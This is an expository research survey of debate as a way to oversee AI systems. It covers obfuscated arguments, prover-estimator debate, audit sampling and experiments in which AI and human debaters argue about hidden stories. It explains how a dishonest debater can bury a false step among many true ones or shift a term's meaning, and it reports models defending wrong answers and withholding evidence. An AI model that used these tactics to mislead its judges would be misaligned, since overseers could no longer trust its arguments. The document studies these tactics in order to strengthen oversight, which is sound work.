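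The judge in a debate also sees the top-level argument, and so knows what each smaller claim is meant to support. Ought's participants each saw only one step of an argument, so they could not have noticed when steps that were individually fine failed to support the conclusion. A judge who follows a debate from the top can notice this, and Barnes and Christiano let debaters contest whether the answers given in a round support the conclusion.

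The reply succeeds for flaws that the opponent can state as a claim and support with a few places in the artifact. It is weaker for the gradual resentment, because the judge knows the book only through the two debaters and the passages they choose. The judge does hear one debater say that the book builds up the resentment and the other deny it, which is more than a reviewer of chapter 9 hears.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

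The reply also assumes that an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is false can tell which supporting claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often keep the opponent from finding that claim. They had people debate physics problems before hired judges. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves.

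Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, they made debaters state explicit claims to counter evasion, and they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater to counter ambiguity. When the debaters were people, a teammate stood in for the copy. The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither knows which one or few of the many steps contain the error.

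Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, although a quick test shows that it has some. Suppose the debate is about whether it does. The honest debater says that it does, because the test says so, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims. In a slightly tightened form, they are:

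- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its own square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime, since any number that can be factored has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The honest debater knows that exactly one of the claims is false but not which one, and it loses the debate if it picks wrong. If it picked right every time as the dishonest debater kept splitting the range, it would find the smaller factor after about a thousand rounds, and so would have factored RSA-2048. In the blockchain game, the honest side recomputes the steps and sees which half is wrong. Here the honest side can't compute the answer, so halving the range doesn't help it find the false claim.

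Barnes and Christiano do not think this example threatens debate, since the honest debater can explain to the judge that factors are hard to find while an error in the short proof would be easy to find. They also give a general recipe for dishonest arguments that cannot be exposed this way. The dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then asserts that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both assertions in the same way.

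In formal logic, the recipe works exactly. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it can't imply something false, and if A is false, so is the first assertion. The debater can split each assertion again using a new statement B, so that "A" becomes "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". However often the debater repeats this, exactly one of the final assertions is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of picking a true one.

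The construction plan is a looser example of this. A builder who has seen many similar jobs may be sure that this one can't finish by October. The plan's author replies that the foundations will be done by May, and that if they are, the building will be ready by October. If the builder is right, at least one of these claims is wrong, but experience of how whole projects turn out may not show which one. The author then supports each claim with two more, about deliveries, drying times and the availability of electricians, until the case has several hundred parts, nearly all of them true.

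### Why honest and dishonest cases look alike

When an opponent cannot find an error, the judge may be unable to tell whether there is one. Suppose the justification for a plan runs to several hundred steps, and one wrong step would make the plan unsound. Even if every step is correct, a dishonest opponent can claim that there must be a mistake somewhere and that nobody could be expected to find it. An honest opponent might say the same about an unsound plan, in which almost every step is correct. To tell the two cases apart, the judge would have to check most of the steps, and then the debate would have saved no work.

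Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones and found none that they trusted. A dishonest argument differs from the reasoning that would really lead someone to the answer, but an honest one may too. An expert who relies on intuition has to replace it with steps that a layperson can follow, and the result may be long and awkward. One of their honest arguments about the physics problems had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. In the final disputes, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

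The evidence consists of constructed cases. Barnes and Christiano could build such an argument for every physics question they studied, and they gave examples, but they did not report how often the arguments won or systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. Their finding shows that people can use the tactic, but not how common it would be among AI debaters.

If the tactic is common, it narrows what debate can settle. A judge could trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it is robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano describe this loss in terms of complexity classes. With computationally unlimited debaters, debate reaches PSPACE, or a larger class if opponents may question saved copies. With debaters limited to polynomial time, it reaches only MA, which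 is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough to check this way.

### Making the author write everything out

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance, so that each could search the other's for an unsupported passage and quote it. A reply under the post agreed that this works, but only when the complete argument is short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate, the first rigorous answer to obfuscated arguments, depends on the same condition.

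Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs few human judgments, ideally a fixed number. The simplest version is a step challenge in which some of the written steps are human judgments. The debaters predict these judgments, and only the disputed step goes to real people. For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater does work proportional to about T log T, which is little more than the work of carrying out the procedure.

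This blocks the RSA-2048 trick, because the dishonest debater would have to support "no prime factor below X" with a written argument in steps that people could check. If the claim is false, some step must be wrong, and an opponent who can check each step will find it. If the argument is too long to write, the debater can't make it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The author follows a written plan, which includes a rule to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each excluded study, the author explains the flaw and predicts what share of people would agree with that verdict, say three quarters. If the opponent objects to one exclusion, the organisers ask human raters about that exclusion alone. The author wins if about three quarters of them agree and loses if the share is clearly different.

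The guarantee for uncertain judgments of this kind also requires a limit on how much small errors can add up. Shifting each of 1,000 judgments by a thousandth, for example, may change the final answer a great deal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every judgment shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of judgments the judge needs then grows with K squared, regardless of the procedure's length. If a conclusion fails whenever any one of T steps fails, K can be close to T, and the method then saves the judge no work.

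A fixed number of judgments can also be large. In the published protocol, the judge draws 192 × d² × log 100 samples for the disputed step, where d is 150 times K. Even with K at 1, that is about 20 million human judgments. Constants in proofs like this are chosen for convenience, and the version the researchers checked by computer uses different ones, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method is practical. A single debate also guarantees the right verdict only 60% of the time, so the organisers would have to repeat it and take the majority verdict.

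The main restriction, which the reader's proposal also ran into, is that the complete argument must exist in writing. The plan's costs, bookings and required inspections all meet this condition. So would a long contract, if each clause can be judged with the passages it refers to. The builder's conviction that the strategy is unwise meets it only if somebody can write out the reasoning behind it, however long, and the obfuscated arguments were troubling because experts often can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what to do when no such text exists and when human judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

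Their method uses two competing debaters, but one may sometimes be enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols for the same kind of procedure, including its human judgments, in which a single party tries to convince the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one such protocol works if the result survives errors in a small share of the judgments, or if the judgments follow a certain algebraic pattern. Human judgments are unlikely to follow that pattern, so the robustness condition matters more in practice. Prover-estimator debate also relies on robustness. It drops the requirement of a complete written argument and instead requires the conclusion to have low sensitivity, meaning that a few false supporting claims can't overturn it.

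## Theory and audit practice: claims about averages and majorities

Some flaws are spread thinly across a whole work, like the optimistic durations in the construction plan. One of them would refute a claim that all 300 durations were sound, but the author claimed only that at most 2% were optimistic, and refuting that takes seven. In a codebase of 10,000 functions, the same claim allows 200 bad functions, so the opponent needs 201. The witness, meaning the set of examples that refutes the claim, therefore grows with the size of the work.

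A false claim is easier to catch if the author has to list the optimistic durations in advance, because a single one missing from the list disproves it. But an honest author may know from past jobs that about 2% of estimates turn out too short without knowing which ones, and so could not write the list.

Hand-picked examples also mislead the judge about how common bad durations are, because an opponent who has read everything will show the worst ones and the author will show the best. The judge can estimate the rate from a random sample, which neither side chooses.

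### How many steps the judge has to open

Suppose a share *p* of the steps is bad and the judge opens *n* steps at random. Each draw misses the bad steps with probability 1 − *p*, so all the draws miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad step, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The judge needs 29 draws if 10% of the steps are bad and 299 if 1% are. The required *n* is approximately 3/*p*.

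The formula does not depend on the length of the work, so 299 draws are enough for a plan of 300,000 steps. In a short work, a judge who never opens the same step twice needs fewer draws. If 3 of 300 steps are bad, such a judge has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in 189 draws.

If the judge rejected the plan after finding one optimistic duration in 29 draws, an author whose true rate was 2% would lose 44% of the time. Auditors therefore set two rates beforehand, the rate they expect in sound work and the highest rate they would accept, called the tolerable rate. With an expected rate of 2% and a tolerable rate of 10%, the judge can draw 89 steps and reject the plan if five or more have optimistic durations. This test rejects about 3% of plans with a true rate of 2% and passes about 5% of plans with a true rate of 10%.

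The required sample grows quickly as the two rates get closer. Telling 2% from 3% with the same reliability takes about 2,600 draws. That makes sense for a large codebase, but for a plan with 300 steps the judge might as well check every step.

A plain random sample gives every step the same chance of being drawn, although some steps matter more. If 20 of the 300 steps concern the foundations, 29 draws miss all of them about one time in eight. Auditors deal with this by stratifying, or sorting the items into groups and drawing from each group separately. They can also weight the draw by value. The judge picks a random dollar from the plan's total price and opens the step that contains it, so a $500,000 step is 20 times as likely to come up as a $25,000 step. The formula then applies to dollars instead of steps. If 10% of the money is in wrongly priced steps, 29 draws will probably include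 at least one of those steps.

Value weighting can miss the cost overrun because it rarely selects a step whose price is far too low and never selects a cost that the author left out. An author who wants to hide an overrun has strong reason to make these errors.

### Risk-limiting election audits

Election officials face a similar problem when they check machine counts. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes audits in which officials examine randomly drawn paper ballots until the evidence for the reported result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full hand count when the reported winner lost. It is not the chance that the final result is wrong, because most reported results are right.

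In a ballot-polling audit, the simplest kind, the auditors only need to know who reportedly won. Suppose the winner reportedly received 60% of the valid votes. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots one at a time. Each vote for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.18, and each vote for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. If the score passes 9.9, they accept the result, and if it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot. Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would bring the score to 10.15 and end the audit.

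A ballot-comparison audit needs more data from the voting machines, which must report how they read each ballot. The auditors draw ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record. With a risk limit of 10%, they can stop after checking 4.8/m ballots if they find no discrepancies, where m is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots cast. The table uses Lindeman and Stark's figures and stopping rule, and assumes two candidates and no invalid ballots.

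| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots expected in a polling audit | Ballots in a comparison audit without discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10% | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,860 | 120 |

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that the sample in a polling audit grows roughly with the square of 1 divided by the margin, while the sample in a comparison audit grows only in proportion to 1 divided by the margin. The size of the electorate hardly matters. According to Lindeman and Stark, about 97 ballots out of 13.7 million could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California at a risk limit of 10%.

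Polling audits need far more ballots when a contest is close. For the 2016 presidential election, *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates the sample that would give a polling audit a 90% chance of finishing in one round. Under an older method, California, where the margin was 32%, needs 148 ballots, and Florida, where it was 1.24%, needs 96,608. A newer method roughly halves these, to 79 and 46,563. The US National Academy of Sciences and the American Statistical Association both recommend risk-limiting audits, but *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes that a very close result may still lead to a full hand count.

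The number of ballots an audit must check also depends heavily on the size of the unit it compares. According to Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, an audit in Connecticut with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit needs about 1,200 ballots if it compares single ballots. It needs more than 500,000 if it compares batch totals, which means counting every ballot in each chosen batch. Georgia's audit of the 2024 presidential race, which had a margin of 2.2%, used batches and covered 753,651 ballots. An earlier Georgia audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) estimates that a ballot-level method would have needed about 1,300.

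The same arithmetic applies to a codebase. The judge can learn almost as much about the error rate from a hundred randomly chosen functions as from a hundred whole modules, with far less reading. However, a function's meaning, unlike a ballot's, may depend on what surrounds it, so a judge who reads functions one by one will miss defects that can be recognized only by reading the surrounding module.

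### Where an honest draw goes wrong

A random draw needs a trustworthy list to draw from. For elections this is the ballot manifest, which records how many ballots each batch holds. In an example from Fuller and colleagues, one batch holds 49 ballots, all for candidate W, and another holds 51, all for candidate L, so L has won. If somebody swaps the two sizes on the manifest, auditors who draw in proportion to the listed sizes will pick a W ballot 51% of the time. A large enough sample will then favour W, the loser, even though every ballot the auditors examine is genuine.

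Repeated identifiers cause a subtler failure. Suppose the auditors draw a paper ballot, read the number printed on it and look up the machine's record for that number. If several ballots carry the same number, one accurate record can match them all. The machine's table then has room for invented records whose numbers appear on no ballot. The auditors will never look up those records, but they count towards the total. Fuller and colleagues counter this by also checking the drawn ballots for repeated and blank numbers.

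An author could make the bad steps look rarer to a judge by listing 20 trivial tasks as separate steps or by listing steps that aren't in the plan. The opponent has read the whole plan and can catch either trick before the sample is drawn, which a judge who sees only a sample would struggle to do.

### Turning the audit into a debate

Nobody appears to have tested a debate built around a random sample, but the auditors' rules suggest what one would look like. For the claim about optimistic durations, it could run as follows:

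1. Both sides agree on the list of items. The author gains by splitting sound steps into several entries, and the opponent gains by merging them, so each side may object to the other's list.
2. They write down what counts as a defect. For example, a duration is optimistic if fewer than one in five comparable jobs finished that quickly. The author will want a narrow definition and the opponent a wide one. They have to settle this before the draw, because afterwards each will know which definition suits the sampled steps. Lindeman and Stark likewise require rules for reading unclear ballots before an audit starts.
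3. The author commits to a rate and hands over a frozen copy of the plan. An author who could edit the plan after the draw would repair only the sampled steps.
4. The organisers set the tolerable rate, the sample size and the number of defects that sinks the claim. If the opponent set the tolerable rate, it could choose one barely above the author's and force the judge to check thousands of items. The author, for its part, can claim a safely high rate, but the judge then learns that the work is worse than it might have been.
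5. A public draw picks the items. In some election audits, observers roll dice to start the random-number generator. Any side that controls the last roll, or can demand a new draw, controls the sample.
6. The debaters argue over each sampled item, with pointers to whatever else in the plan bears on it. Both can try to wear the judge down with long arguments over borderline cases, so each item gets a fixed number of turns.
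7. The judge counts the defects and applies the rule from step 4. The losing side will want more draws, and the organisers should allow them only under a rule fixed in advance.

The opponent is useful mainly in steps 1, 2 and 6. A delivery in a distant step of the plan may determine whether ten days is optimistic for pouring a floor, and the opponent can show that delivery to the judge. The opponent may also submit examples it found itself, as long as the judge leaves them out of the count. Election auditors can similarly add targeted samples.

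The judge's mistakes are a bigger threat than a rigged draw. Suppose the judge recognises every real defect but also marks 5% of the sound steps as defective. A plan with a true defect rate of 2% then appears to have a rate of about 7%. Under the rule of 89 draws and a limit of four defects, its honest author would lose nearly three times in four. An error of this size is plausible, given how much rhetorical tricks changed verdicts in the detective-story experiment. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

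The procedure also works only for flaws that are spread across many steps. A random sample of 29 steps contains both halves of the crane conflict less than 1% of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

Random checks can also help with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false claim. If a conclusion rests on many claims and survives a few errors, a dishonest author has to get many of them wrong to reach a false conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds a debate on this idea. The author, called the prover, breaks the claim into sub-claims. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, not which one is false.

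The debate runs roughly like this:

1. The author states an answer, and the opponent gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The author offers a few sub-claims that would settle the question. It also says whether the opponent's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The opponent gives probabilities for the sub-claims. The rules use them to work out what the opponent's last probability should have been.
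4. If the two disagree in the direction that the author predicted, the author gains points in proportion to the gap. If they disagree in the other direction, the author loses points.
5. The author picks one sub-claim, and the process repeats with higher stakes. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the opponent's estimates.

Suppose the author offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to name the false one and would guess wrong nine times in ten. Under these rules, the opponent says each sub-claim has a 10% chance of being false. The author will probably continue with a true one, for which the opponent's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the author hides the error among ten more sub-claims in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The author knows something is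 wrong with the estimates but cannot gain from this.

When an AI system submits a large code change, its opponent may suspect a bug without being able to find it. The opponent can give low probabilities to the claims that parts of the code work, and the author then has to supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't rest on any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an opponent with not much more computing power than the author can always find estimates that the author, on average, cannot tell from the truth. The extra computation in their bound grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims per round. Ten sub-claims multiply it by about a billion, so each round can have only a few.

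The theorem also requires the argument to be stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. A small ρ means the conclusion is not very sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem. Three of the co-authors found the mistake, and the corrected definition limits the probability of error in each sub-claim separately.

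An author with a correct but unstable argument loses the debate, because the rules give no way to distinguish it from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this makes the method less useful but no less safe, since an honest opponent can beat wrong arguments whether or not they are stable. The author also needs to find only one stable way to break the claim down, even if many unstable ways exist.

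The guarantee holds on average over many questions. This suits the training of AI systems, because a dishonest strategy earns less reward over thousands of debates and so training discourages it. But the guarantee doesn't cover a single case, such as one construction plan that a judge has to assess.

### The majority example and its price

In October 2026, four of the same researchers published a protocol with a guarantee that holds for each question. Li and colleagues base it on fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of computation that equals the ρ in the definition of stability. A block is a set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if all of them were wrong. Each sub-claim gets a weight, and the weights in every block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition.

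Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the author says 66 of them, or two thirds, are sound and support the claim. To overturn the majority, at least 17 of those 66 would have to fail, which would leave 49. The best weights give each of the 66 papers 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or just under 4. If the conclusion is false, the author has lied about at least 17 of the 66, so a paper drawn at random from them exposes a lie about one time in four.

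If the author claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, one bad paper overturns the majority. Each paper then has weight 1, the sensitivity is 50, and the opponent can't be sure of catching the lie without checking all 50.

| Papers claimed to support, out of 99 | Failures needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Chance that one random check exposes a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
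| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

The table shows the same pattern as the comparison audits. The author has committed to a verdict on each paper, as the voting machine has to a reading of each ballot, and when the margin is narrow, the work grows in proportion to 1 divided by the margin.

The protocol applies this at several levels. The author breaks the claim into sub-claims and gives an answer for each. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the opponent shows this and the author loses at once. Otherwise the opponent draws one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The author breaks that sub-claim down, and the process repeats until a person can judge the last one directly. An author with a correct answer and a stable breakdown always wins. The opponent needs to understand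 how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which part is false.

At each level, a run that has reached a false claim moves to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Each run ends with one human judgment, so 191 judgments give at least a 95% chance of catching it. If every claim in the three levels had 99 sub-claims, a full check would take 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000 judgments. If the sensitivity were 50 at each level, the guaranteed chance per run would be only 1 in 125,000, and the saving would largely disappear.

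Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. For arguments with sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, the number of human judgments needed to find a false claim grows as ρ to the power *d*. In the example above, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgments. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole tree of claims and has an honest opponent's help.

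This result assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask. It also counts the questions the opponent asks while preparing its case. An opponent with time to work through the entire tree can still reduce the judge's share to one judgment, as in a step challenge. Li and colleagues think any protocol that does better must drop the black-box assumption in some way, though they consider it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgment like computer code.

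With a random draw, the opponent has much less to do than in an ordinary debate. The single-party protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* need no opponent for conclusions that hold despite a few errors. So where both sides accept the sub-claims and the rule for combining them, an opponent is useful mainly for disputing definitions and individual items.

### Which judgments are stable enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect sensitivity to be low where many uncertain pieces of evidence add up, as in empirical science and legal argument, and high in mathematical proofs, where one false step invalidates the result. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims with proof-checking software and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

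Many judgments of large works, like proofs, fail if any one part fails, so their sensitivity equals the number of parts. Examples are "the codebase has no exploitable hole", "the contract protects the client" and "the novel never contradicts itself". Claims about majorities, such as "most functions have adequate tests" or "most of the dialogue is lively", can have low sensitivity, provided that well over half of the parts meet the standard.

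The same claim can be sensitive to small changes in one version of a work and stable in another. Suppose that 60 of the plan's steps must happen one after another and the schedule has no slack. A single overrun then makes the building late, and the claim that it will be ready by October has a sensitivity of 60. If the schedule can absorb 15 overruns, it takes 16 to make the building late, and the sensitivity drops to 3.75. Requiring stability therefore rewards authors who leave slack, but it also penalizes an author whose tight schedule would have worked.

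*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making judgments robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against a careless judge, but it doesn't help with a contract that one bad clause would ruin, because ten careful readers would agree that the clause is bad and the contract would still fail.

Shared errors can undermine a claim that looks stable. If the 66 supporting papers all relied on one faulty instrument, a draw would almost always pick a bad paper, but every check would still pass if the judge couldn't recognise the fault in any single paper. Low sensitivity limits how well an author can hide false claims among true ones, but it doesn't help with claims that people consistently misjudge.

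The assumption matters in practice because UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, relies on it in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch concerns an AI agent that is trained through debate and does research inside an AI company. It compares the debate with an imaginary procedure, one that would take far too much work to run, in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. A real debate would only approximate the results, so the safety case needs a claim that small errors don't change the outcome. UK AISI leaves the box for evidence of that claim blank.

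Under prover-estimator debate, questions without a stable argument would get no answer. UK AISI regards this as safe, but it could rule out many of the checks a research agent needs. One example in the sketch is "are there untrue claims in this paper?" An opponent who finds an untrue claim can settle the question by pointing to it. If nobody finds one, the verdict that the paper has none depends on every claim in it, so it is as sensitive to a single error as a proof is.

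UK AISI also describes a way to cheat that random checks may miss. An author can define the same term differently in different sub-claims, so that each sub-claim is true but the whole argument is invalid. In the construction plan, "finished" might mean "structurally complete" in the step that promises October and "ready to occupy" in the contract with the client. A judge who sees only the last sub-claim would not notice the inconsistency. Step 2 of the sampling procedure guards against this for only one definition, and a long argument has many terms.

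If most of the ten faint signs that the plan's strategy is unwise clearly pointed the same way, a majority verdict on them would be stable, and a few random checks would test it. Both sides would still have to accept majority voting as the rule. UK AISI lists whether instability is a problem in practice among its questions for future experiments.

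## Experiments: debates about stories the judge cannot read

The theorems describe ideal debaters. Researchers have mostly tested real ones with a single design. Two debaters read a short story, and a judge who has not read it answers a question about it, using only what the debaters write and quote. This tests one skill an opponent would need under the construction plan, picking a few passages from a long text that lead a judge to the truth about it, but it does not test the search for defects.

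### The questions and the rules

The best-known experiments all use a collection of texts and questions that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) describe in *QuALITY*. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write multiple-choice questions about it. The texts are 1,500 to 6,000 words long. The debate papers give larger figures, up to about 8,000, because they count tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

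Pang and colleagues then gave each question to five people who had 45 seconds to skim or search the text, and to at least three others who had no time limit. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong and the unhurried readers got it right. About half of the 6,737 questions are hard. Debate researchers use the hard questions, mostly those about science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s that few judges will know.

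Each question has four possible answers. For a debate, the researchers usually keep the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting, and assign one to each debater. A consultant defends one of the same two answers.

### What a verified quote guarantees

The judge sees the story directly only through verified quotes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters mark the words they claim to be quoting. A program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and case, and labels each quote as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes, but language models acting as judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

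Without this check, a lying debater could invent a different story. Khan and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge did worse than usual when the debaters could argue but not quote, and much better than usual when they could only quote, so free argument helped the liar more than the honest debater.

A match shows only that the words occur somewhere in the story. They may come from a character who is lying, or from the second half of a sentence that began with a denial. Since the program ignores punctuation, a debater could drop a question mark and turn a character's doubt into a statement. The program also cannot make anyone quote a passage that hurts their case. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge chose wrongly, and in 74% of the failed consultancies the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from a dishonest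 adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

Real quotes can also support a false conclusion. In one debate, two copies of a model argued over why a family in a story is travelling together. One said they were missionaries who wanted to colonise planets, and quoted a relative who says, "We can have all the babies we want." The other said they were travelling to make money, and quoted a grandfather's boast that he had made a hundred million dollars. The answers conflict, so at least one debater used real quotes to defend a false answer.

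### One question and the quotes each side brought

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates such a dispute with a randomly chosen question. In the story, an alien ship controlled by a machine is carrying off a group of people, including a man called Kane. The question is about the ship's main concern. The correct answer is that it must deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it must deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters who are pursuing them.

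The writer who defended the correct answer cited three moments in the story. The machine begs the passengers not to hurt themselves, because its masters would be displeased. It admits that it will have failed if they arrive dead. When Kane threatens to kill everyone, it agrees to take them back to the Moon. The opposing writer quoted the same plea about displeased masters and added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

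At this point both cases rested on one genuine line, so checking the quotes could not show which was right. In the next round, the defender of the wrong answer quoted a passenger's remark about "rabbits in a snare" to argue that the ship was a trap. The other debater replied with the machine's assurance that "my masters merely wish to question and examine you", which fits scientists far better than bounty hunters.

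The honest side also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. As with the missing safety inspection, no quote can prove this, but the other side could have refuted it with one line from the story and offered none. Although the answer draws on several scenes, a judge could decide from two short passages and the other side's failure to quote a line about bounty hunters.

### Debates between people

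The first experiments found no benefit. In an early study, Parrish and colleagues gave people one argument for each answer, and the arguments did not help. They then added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers. The 16 judges, the best performers in a pilot, could look at the story for up to five minutes per judgment, so it was not fully hidden. They always saw the quotes, and for some questions they also saw the arguments.

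Judges who saw only quotes were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures come from the version in which judges had only a weak reason to abstain. Because this experiment compared quotes alone with quotes plus prose, it provides little evidence about whether an opponent's choice of quotes helps. The group's earlier study had found that quotes raised accuracy.

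Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judge, used skilled debaters and let the judge decide when to stop. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotes. The judge could ask questions but lost a little of the final score for each extra round. Without this penalty, a judge could have kept going until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

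Judges answered correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly weak on its own. The conditions were also not perfectly matched, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project. They estimated that judges could expect at most about 92.5% accuracy because some questions are ambiguous.

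The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or fewer than 1,000 characters, so judges were not reading the story piecemeal through the quotes. Consultants revealed 5.8%, but their judges did worse. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, a dishonest consultant had kept the decisive evidence from the judge. Michael and colleagues concluded that a debater's claims become more believable when an informed opponent had the chance to refute them and did not.

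The same experiment showed no advantage for debate when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did and often repeated itself. It was also a poor liar. Judges in the AI consultancies chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

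### Debates between AI models

Khan and colleagues got better arguments from AI models by having the debating model write 16 versions of its argument for each turn. Another model, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, and both were limited to 900 words because AI judges tend to favour longer arguments.

Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were 60% accurate. GPT-4-Turbo scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions, and 92.5% when it could read the story. The human figures come from 21 judges and only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy in each earlier trial that compared the two.

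The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were. If this pattern held for large artifacts, better AI systems would make debate more reliable and consultants less reliable. Khan and colleagues warn, however, that the training of their models favours honesty, and the models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. An author who wants a flawed codebase accepted may lie with more conviction.

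In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and several weaker models as judges. They used QuALITY and two other sets of questions with a hidden source text. One has short articles that judges may not need, and the other has science questions with an article that explains the answer. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy or without the text, but no better than when they read the text. Debate is therefore worth using only when the judge cannot read the whole work. The researchers also paired each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, which is probably easier to reject than the most tempting one.

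### Whether the replies mattered

In all of these comparisons, a debate differs from a consultancy in two ways. The judge hears evidence for both answers, and each side can respond to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the two effects in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to win debates against copies of itself. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had tuned on verdicts from the two earlier studies.

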